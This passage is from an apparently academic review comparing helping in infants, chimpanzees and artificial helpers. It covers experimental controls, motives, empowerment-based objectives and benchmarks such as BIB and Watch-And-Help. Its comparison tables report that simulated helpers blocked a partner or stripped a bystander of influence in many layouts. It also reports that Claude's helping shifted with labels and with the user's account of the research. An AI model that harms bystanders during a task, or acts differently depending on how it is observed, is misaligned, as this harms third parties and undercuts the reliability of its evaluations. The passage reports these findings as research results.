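The strongest claims on each side go beyond the evidence. Infants can be born with a tendency to help that still depends on experience to develop, and *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that current theorists favour this kind of account. Researchers who use infants as a standard for artificial helpers can't treat any one rate of helping as the natural human level, because the rate depends on where the infants live, how their parents ask for help and perhaps what they played before the test. A better standard is the difference in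 helping between a condition in which someone needs help and its control, because the children in both conditions have the same upbringing.

### Concern for the person or interest in the activity?

Infants might pick up a marker because they want the adult to have it, or because they like joining in with what adults do. Dahl and Paulus develop the second idea in *From Interest to Obligation*, where they propose that early helping grows out of interest and a sense of obligation comes later. Toddlers who "help" with the laundry by putting clothes in a box may take them out again shortly afterwards, which supports this view. A third possibility is that infants simply want to see an interrupted action finished, which is the goal Baraglia's robot was built to pursue.

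The usual experiments have trouble separating a wish to help from a wish to see the task completed. In Vreden and colleagues' study, the researchers didn't count it as help when infants put the dropped cup on the experimenter's tower, because the infants might only have wanted to complete the tower. They did count handing the cup to the experimenter, although an infant could also do that just to see the tower grow.

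Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) looked for evidence of children's motives in their pupils, which widen when a person is aroused. Two-year-olds saw an adult who needed an object that was out of reach. Some could help, some saw another person help, and some saw nobody help. The children's pupils were wider when nobody helped, and about equally small whether they or someone else helped.

This counts against the idea that the children wanted to join in, or to earn thanks or a favour in return, because a child who only watches gets none of these. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they wanted to see the action finished, because the adult gets the object and finishes the task in both helping conditions. Wide pupils show that the children were aroused, but not whether the cause was sympathy or suspense.

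In Warneken's 2013 experiment, toddlers solved problems that an adult hadn't noticed. This makes the unfinished-action account less plausible, because the adult had made no attempt that the child could complete.

Martin and Olson (2013) separated what an adult asked for from what she needed. For example, an adult might ask a three-year-old for a particular cup to pour water into, but the cup was damaged and wouldn't hold water. The children often withheld it and offered one that worked. They were more willing to hand over the requested object when it suited the adult's purpose. A child who was only obeying, or only completing the action of passing the cup, would have had no reason to treat usable and unusable objects differently.

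Children may also help because they want to look good. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* tested this with a table-tennis ball that fell into an apparatus on the adult's side and could be retrieved only with a lever on the child's side. Toddlers helped even when the adult couldn't know who had done it, so wanting her approval probably isn't the whole explanation.

A child can care about someone and also enjoy helping them. The British Psychological Society's *Two-year-olds seem to find helping others as rewarding as helping themselves* describes studies in which children found either a marble they could use themselves or a clothes peg that a researcher needed. Observers rated the children's mood as similarly positive in both cases, though in one study the children smiled more at the marble. The researchers suggest that these good feelings reinforce helping. If so, a child could help for both reasons,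 and a test that required one motive or the other would misclassify her.

The evidence that children help out of concern is fairly good by the age of two or three. It is much weaker at 14 or 18 months, because the experiments that better distinguish between motives tested older children. An artificial helper that returns a dropped marker but leaves a deliberately thrown one matches what 18-month-olds did, but several motives could explain that behavior. To match the three-year-olds, it would also have to refuse a request when the requested object wouldn't serve the partner's purpose.

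### Do chimpanzees help on purpose?

In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) suggest that apparent helping may be a by-product of the equipment. When a chimpanzee sees another animal handle an object, it often becomes interested in that object, an effect called stimulus enhancement. A chimpanzee that removes a peg for this reason would let its partner reach the food without intending to help.

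Tennie and colleagues therefore gave the same action opposite effects. They tested 13 chimpanzees at the Ugandan sanctuary where the earlier door experiment had taken place. A partner across a corridor could shake peanuts out of a box when it was unlocked. Removing a peg unlocked the box for six of the 13 chimpanzees and locked it for the other seven. A chimpanzee that wanted to help should remove the peg in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

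The helpers first faced this choice without training. The researchers then tested what the helpers had learned by removing the partner and opening a passage, so that the helpers could get the peanuts themselves. Next, the researchers trained the helpers to work the box for their own benefit, repeated the test, and brought the partners back. Two chimpanzees failed the training, which left six in one group and five in the other.

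| Situation | Removed the peg when this unlocked the box | Removed the peg when this locked the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, partner at the box, first trial | 83% | 86% |
| Before training, peanuts available to the helper | 25% | 61% |
| After training, peanuts available to the helper | 96% | 0% |
| After training, partner at the box | About 7% | 15% |

Before training, helpers in both groups removed the peg at similar rates, and did so less often as the trials went on. This fits the by-product account. But the second row shows that the chimpanzees didn't understand the apparatus, since the group that needed to remove the peg to get peanuts usually left it in place. Melis and colleagues therefore argue that the first experiment shows nothing about helping, because a chimpanzee can't intend an effect it doesn't know its action will have.

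The results after training are harder to dismiss. The six helpers that could unlock the box almost always did so for themselves and almost never for a partner. They were no more likely to unlock it when the partner was at the box than when the partner was in another room and could not use the peanuts.

Melis and colleagues question whether the other group of chimpanzees understood its version of the task. The box was already giving out peanuts during that group's training, so the chimpanzees could have ignored the peg without learning that it mattered. Jensen and colleagues reply that the chimpanzees removed the peg in most of the early training trials and had to learn to stop. This reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't fix the problem with comparing the groups. Once both groups had almost stopped touching the peg, too little apparent helping remained to explain as a by-product.

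The experiment illustrates a dilemma that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues describe in animal research. Animals given too little training may not understand the task, while those given too much may act out of habit, or learn to expect food and lose interest when none comes.

### Could the helpers see that their partners needed help?

Melis and colleagues also argue that the partner's need wasn't obvious, because the peanuts fell into an opaque trough. They combined six earlier experiments and found that chimpanzees helped more when the partner showed a need, for example by reaching for an object or trying a door. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.73 standard deviations, but they report no margin of error, and Melis or Warneken had worked on five of the six experiments.

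Jensen and colleagues point out that the food box was transparent and that the helpers had used it themselves. They add that some partners did signal, by calling, clapping or stamping. They claim that this made helpers less likely to unlock the box, but their own figures don't support that. Helpers unlocked it in about 2 of 22 trials with a signal (9%) and 3 of 50 without one (6%).

The reported p-value, below 0.001, matches a comparison between the 20 trials that had a signal but no help and the 3 that had help but no signal. That comparison shows that signalling was more common than helping, not that signals discouraged helping. With only five acts of help, the data can't show much about whether signals encouraged or discouraged it.

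A better argument for stimulus enhancement comes from Jensen and colleagues' new analysis of videos from an earlier experiment by Melis. Helpers approached the peg more often when the partner was active (p = 0.010), but once there they were not significantly more likely to remove it (p = 0.219). The partner's activity may therefore have attracted their attention without making them want to help. But the second comparison involved only ten chimpanzees, and approaching the peg could itself be part of an attempt to help.

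Melis and colleagues tested the attention account on the door experiment by Warneken and colleagues. If a moving chain attracted the helper, more movement should have led to more releases. In 37 trials, more movement was instead weakly associated with fewer releases (rank correlation −0.29, p = 0.079). This gives the attention account no support, but it doesn't show that movement discourages help, since the partner may have pulled harder because no help was coming.

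The by-product account has the most difficulty explaining the experiment in which chimpanzees chose among seven objects. Interest in the tray could explain why a helper picked something up, but not why it was more likely to choose the tool its partner needed when it could see the partner's task. Tennie and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees in such studies may be giving in to begging. That could explain why they gave anything at all, but partners begged even when the helper's view was blocked, so it doesn't explain why helpers chose better when they could see the task.

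Chimpanzees therefore probably help on purpose in some situations, though not reliably. Their reasons may still be self-interested. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos help fairly readily when it requires little of them, and suggests that they may be offering friendship when they help an animal that isn't yet a friend. This would still count as helping under Kopp and colleagues' definition, which doesn't specify a motive.

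Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, warn that research comparing apes with children relies too heavily on Western children and on tasks designed around them. If apes and children perform differently on a task, the difference may partly reflect how well the task suits each species.

Chimpanzee success rates differ so much between experiments that no single rate makes a sensible pass mark for an artificial helper. The method used by Tennie and colleagues is more useful. A benchmark could include one action that helps the partner in some trials and hinders her in others, and a separate check that the helper knows what the action does. A helper that acted equally often in both kinds of trial would get no credit for the times it happened to help.

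## How do artificial helpers compare with infants and apes?

No published study appears to have given an artificial agent one of the infant or ape helping tasks together with its control condition. Such a study could have gone unnoticed, since robotics, machine learning and developmental psychology have separate journals and conferences. The closest experiments each leave out part of this design.

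Baraglia modelled his robot's tasks on Warneken and Tomasello's. But in his simulation, the other individual failed at all seven actions that the system watched, so a system that always acted would have looked as helpful as one that responded to failure. *Predictive learning*, a later article on the same model, reports that the robot does nothing when a person completes an action. This is closer to a control condition, but the robot might still act if someone threw a marker down on purpose. A robot that had learned to draw after picking up a marker could mistake the throw for an interrupted drawing.

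Unlike the chimpanzees' door experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues' door task for a simulated helper has no second door for the partner to want instead.

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) varies how much effort helping takes in a simulation with a tall agent and a short one. The short agent can't reach a yellow fruit, but the tall one can pick it and drop it. The researchers make helping harder by widening the desert between the yellow fruit and a patch of red fruit, since the agents can't eat while crossing it. An act counts as help only if the short agent first tries and fails to get the fruit, and later eats it. This rule doesn't penalize a tall agent for also dropping fruit that nobody wants.

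More recently, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether language models would comfort a struggling peer or give something up for it. Across settings, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time, and other models did so 27% to 32% of the time. Claude helped more when the peer expressed more distress and when helping required less sacrifice, as would be expected if it were concerned for the peer. But its behaviour also changed with the label given to the peer and with the user's description of the research, neither of which alters what the peer needs.

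### Infants and neural networks watching the same videos

The closest direct comparison between infants and machines tests what they expect other agents to do, not whether they help. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) introduced animated videos in which simple shapes move around a grid. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed such videos to 11-month-old infants over Zoom and to three neural networks.

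In each of six tasks, the observer watches eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then two test videos. One test video looks different from the earlier ones but fits the agent's apparent goal, while the other looks similar but conflicts with it. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. The researchers measured a network's surprise as its largest error in predicting the agent's next movement or the next video frame. The main experiment had 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each task.

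| Task | What should be surprising | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to a different object after two objects swap places | Surprised (p = 0.049) | One expected the agent to return to the same place, and two had no expectation |
| Multi-agent | The original agent, not a newcomer, chooses a different object | No clear difference (p = 0.071, in the opposite direction) | No difference |
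| Inaccessible goal | The agent changes objects although it can still reach the old one | No difference (p = 0.891) | One was surprised |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes a detour that is no longer necessary | Surprised (p = 0.008) | Surprised, more strongly than infants |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that has always taken needless detours takes another | No clear difference (p = 0.119) | Did not expect a direct route |
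| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key it doesn't need | No difference (p = 0.853) | Surprised, but only when the barrier was gone |

The goal-directed result matters most for helping. One network predicted that the agent would return to a place, whereas infants expected it to go after an object. A helper that made the network's prediction would search the cabinet where its partner last found a plate, even if someone had since moved the plates. The infant result is only just significant, but an earlier experiment with 24 infants gave a similar one (p = 0.040).

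Some of the networks' successes probably had simple causes. In the instrumental task, a network that had learned why the agent needed a key should have shown surprise whenever the key was useless. The networks showed surprise when there was no barrier, but not when the barrier didn't block the way. The network that succeeded in the inaccessible-goal task may have learned only that obstacles block objects and that agents move to objects.

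Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to take a direct route. Their evidence is weak, because the infants showed no clear surprise when such an agent took another detour. The conclusion depends on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with an efficient agent (p = 0.484), which doesn't show that infants treated the two agents alike.

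The overall similarity scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers put the infants' looking times and the networks' surprise on a common scale and calculated the typical gap between them. The gaps were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492 for the three networks, but only 0.143 for an imaginary observer that scored zero on everything. By this measure, an observer with no expectations resembled the infants more than any network did. The infants' average scores were close to zero, so strong surprise at the right event could make a network score as less similar to them.

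These were small networks trained for this purpose, and researchers soon tried other methods. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, report that a video transformer, a different kind of neural network, matched infants more closely, although their error analysis still found problems. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) is closer in approach to NOPA, which compares possible goals by how well they explain an agent's actions. Stojnić and colleagues left such methods out because a video doesn't come with a list of the agents and objects in it.

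Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an observer could help, because the observer only has to watch. Most of the videos also show an agent getting what it wants, whereas the infants in Warneken and Tomasello's study saw someone fail. The inaccessible-goal task comes closest to showing a need, because the agent can no longer get its usual object. Infants tested on that task showed no difference in surprise, and Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the rearranged obstacles may have confused them.

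### The dropped marker in numbers

Suppose that in the out-of-reach task an adult can bring about four different outcomes without her marker and eight with it. Returning the marker raises her empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The gain is 1 bit whether she dropped the marker by accident or threw it away, so a helper that considers only her empowerment does the same in both cases. If the designer subtracts a penalty of 0.3 for effort, the helper still returns the marker both times, with a value of 0.7. A penalty above 1 would make it leave the marker both times, so no penalty makes it distinguish between the two cases.

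A goal-inferring helper starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants the marker. It assumes that she would reach for the marker with a probability of 0.8 if she wanted it and 0.05 if she didn't. Bayes' rule then gives

P(wants it | reaches) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

P(wants it | doesn't reach) = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

If returning a wanted marker has a value of 1 and the effort subtracts 0.3, helping has a value of 0.5 after a reach and −0.25 without one. The helper therefore returns the marker only if she reaches for it. This result depends on the effort penalty as well as on the inference about what she wants. With a penalty below 0.05, the helper would return the marker even without a reach, because a small chance that she wanted it would outweigh the effort. A designer could prevent this by also subtracting for her annoyance at getting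 back something she had thrown away.

Effective empowerment, which depends on what she tends to do, can fall between these two. Suppose she uses all four outcomes without the marker equally often. Once she has the marker, she uses it a fraction u of the time, spread equally over the four new outcomes. If each action has a certain result, the gain from returning the marker is the entropy of whether she uses it:

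gain = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂ (1 − u)

| How often she would use the marker | Gain |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 bits |
| 50% of the time | 1 bit |
| 95% of the time | 0.29 bits |
| Always | 0 bits |

If the helper expects the adult to use a dropped marker half the time and a discarded one 5% of the time, a cost of 0.3 is just enough to make it return only the dropped one. But it needs a record of the throw to form these different expectations. If it sees only that a marker is on the floor, it will predict the same use in both cases. Another problem, shown in the last two rows, is that the helper has no more reason to return the marker to an adult who is almost certain to draw with it than to one who will hardly use it.

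A helper coupled to its partner's energy would leave the marker on the floor in both conditions, because returning it would not raise the partner's energy. To help, the helper would need to be coupled to a variable that losing the marker affects, such as the adult's frustration, and have a way to observe that variable.

The goal-inferring helper can also fail to help if she hasn't noticed that the marker fell. She won't reach for it even if she wants it, so the lack of a reach is no evidence about her wishes. A helper that overlooks this lowers its estimate to 0.05. One that accounts for her knowledge keeps it at 0.2, which is still too low to justify returning the marker. It would need other evidence, such as a half-finished drawing in front of her. If that raised its initial estimate to 0.7, returning the marker would have a value of 0.4.

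### Other changes to the situation

Experimenters can vary other things besides need. In the table, "measured" means that the effect is an experimental result. "Derived" means that the effect follows from the helper's objective if the helper pursues it perfectly. "Unknown" means that none of these experiments tested the effect, although others may have.

| Change | Children | Apes | Goal-inferring helper | Other-empowerment helper | Need-coupled helper |
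|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner needs help | Measured: more help | Measured: more help in some tasks | Derived: more help | Derived: no effect if she gains options either way | Measured: more selective sharing if it sees her energy |
| Partner asks | Measured: most help comes before an appeal | Measured: much more help | Derived: more help, because asking reveals the goal | Derived: no effect | Derived: no effect unless asking reveals a need |
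| Helping takes more effort | Measured: earlier helpers continue | Measured: earlier helpers continue | Derived: less help | Derived: less help if the designer subtracts a cost | Measured: no rescue when energy use is high |
| Helper gets a reward | Measured: no effect found at 18 months | Measured: no effect found in sanctuary chimpanzees | Derived: no effect unless the objective includes it | Derived: no effect unless the objective includes it | Derived: more help if the reward is food and the helper is hungry |
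| Partner hasn't noticed the accident | Measured: two-year-olds help | Unknown | Derived: depends on its model of what she knows | Derived: helps as usual | Derived: helps if it detects a need |
| Partner asks for a useless object | Measured: three-year-olds often offer a working one | Unknown | Derived: depends on whether the goal is the object or its use | Derived: prefers the object that adds more options | Derived: no effect unless the object meets a need |
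| A bystander is present | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: she loses influence in 49–96% of layouts | Measured: she loses influence in 27–56% of layouts | Derived: her needs don't count |

Only two rows, need and effort, have experiments on both living and artificial helpers, and in both the artificial results come from need-coupled agents. These agents handled food in very simple environments, so they are only loosely comparable to infants who hand over markers. The bystander figures for goal inference come from Yang and colleagues' helper that could see its partner's goal. A helper that had to infer the goal might do either more harm or less.

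An artificial helper's response to the useless request would depend on how its designer described the goal. A helper with a Watch-And-Help goal, such as a wine glass on the table, would fetch a cracked glass as readily as an intact one. To match the three-year-olds, it would have to represent what the adult wanted the glass for.

### Similar failures with different causes

Toddlers who put laundry in a box and then take it out again undo an adult's work, and so does Puig and colleagues' Watch-And-Help planner when it has the wrong goal. The planner became useful when it received the true goal. But if Dahl and Paulus are right that toddlers join in because they enjoy the activity, telling them what the adult wants might not make them stop.

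Helpers can also block their partners for different reasons. In Tennie and colleagues' study, many chimpanzees locked their partner's food box before they had learned what the peg did, but they rarely did so after training. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper kept its partner out of a dead end because its objective favoured doing so. A better understanding of the environment wouldn't have stopped this helper from blocking its partner, and might have made it more effective at it.

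They all over-help. Bonobos passed one tool after another when they lost nothing by it, chimpanzees released a chain that was no use to their partner, and coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy gave the partner too much food. In the marker example, a goal-inferring helper that loses almost nothing by helping would also give too much, even if it accurately estimated what the partner wanted. Over-helping therefore doesn't by itself show that a helper has misunderstood.

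Some helpers wait too long. When helping took more effort, Warneken and colleagues found that infants gave 67% of their help before the person appealed to them, while chimpanzees gave only 33%. In a study by Yamamoto and colleagues, chimpanzees rarely gave a partner a tool unless asked, even when they could see which one the partner needed. The GPT-4o helper in CHAIC also held back, but it was waiting to learn its partner's goal, so telling it the goal should make it help sooner. Kimi K2.5 may have shown low proactivity in office work because it failed to anticipate requirements or because it anticipated them and didn't act. The score doesn't show which.

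### Bodies, training and scores

Baraglia's iCub took about 5.1 seconds on average to begin pushing the car and 5.2 seconds to begin covering the marker. Warneken and Tomasello's 18-month-olds also took 5.2 seconds on average to help. The match is a coincidence, because under Baraglia's formula the robot acts about 0.9 seconds after the usual delay it has learned from its own movements. A robot with slower arms would learn a longer delay and wait longer before helping, even with the same motive and understanding of the person.

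Bodies also affect the other comparisons, including those of infant and chimpanzee response times. In Disempower-Grid, letting the helper move any box instead of only adjacent ones changed how often it harmed the bystander, although its objective stayed the same. A difference between a child and a simulated helper could likewise come from what each can physically do.

Training histories differ even more. The infants in BIB had never seen its videos before the experiment, while the networks had trained on thousands of related ones. The networks predicted new examples of their training tasks well, and failed mainly when a test required them to combine what they had learned. Baraglia's iCub practised each movement twice before it met a person who needed that movement. In Baraglia and colleagues' earlier simulation, the system went from helping in 0% of failures to helping in 19% as it saw more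 completed actions. Infants and chimpanzees arrive with months or years of unrecorded experience, which may include rewards for handing things to people.

Language models are also hard to compare with infants and apes because their training text may include descriptions of the original experiments. A model that returns a dropped marker in a written version of the experiment might be repeating a result from that text. Researchers would need new problems with matching control conditions. They would also need to vary names and labels separately from whether someone needs help, given how much names and labels affected Claude.

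Researchers can run a test on artificial helpers that they can't run on infants. Sanyal could switch off his agent's coupling and leave its planner and possible actions unchanged. When he did this in the corridor, the rate of helping fell from 1 to 0 and the partner's final energy fell from 0.27 to 0.02. This is stronger evidence about why the agent helps than a child's behaviour could provide about why the child helps. The exact rates are less informative, because the agent does the same thing every time.

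The usual scores can't be compared directly either. Speedup can be calculated only if the partner can finish alone, and an adult who can't reach a marker never gets it without help. A researcher could use a time limit in place of the missing solo time, but the score would then depend on the limit. If the helper returns the marker in 10 steps, the speedup is 9 with a limit of 100 steps and 24 with a limit of 250. The score in the infant experiments is the difference in helping between conditions where the adult needs help and conditions where the adult doesn't. Watch-And-Help can't provide this score because its partner always has a task to finish.

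The difference in helping rates between conditions could be used to compare all three groups if researchers gave artificial helpers a control condition. In the chimpanzees' door experiment, this difference rose from 11 percentage points in the first two trials to 50 in the last two. In the marker example, which uses invented numbers, the goal-inferring helper would score 100 points and the pure empowerment helper 0. The helper coupled only to energy would also score 0, because it never returns the marker, so a fair comparison has to report the rate in each condition as well as the difference.
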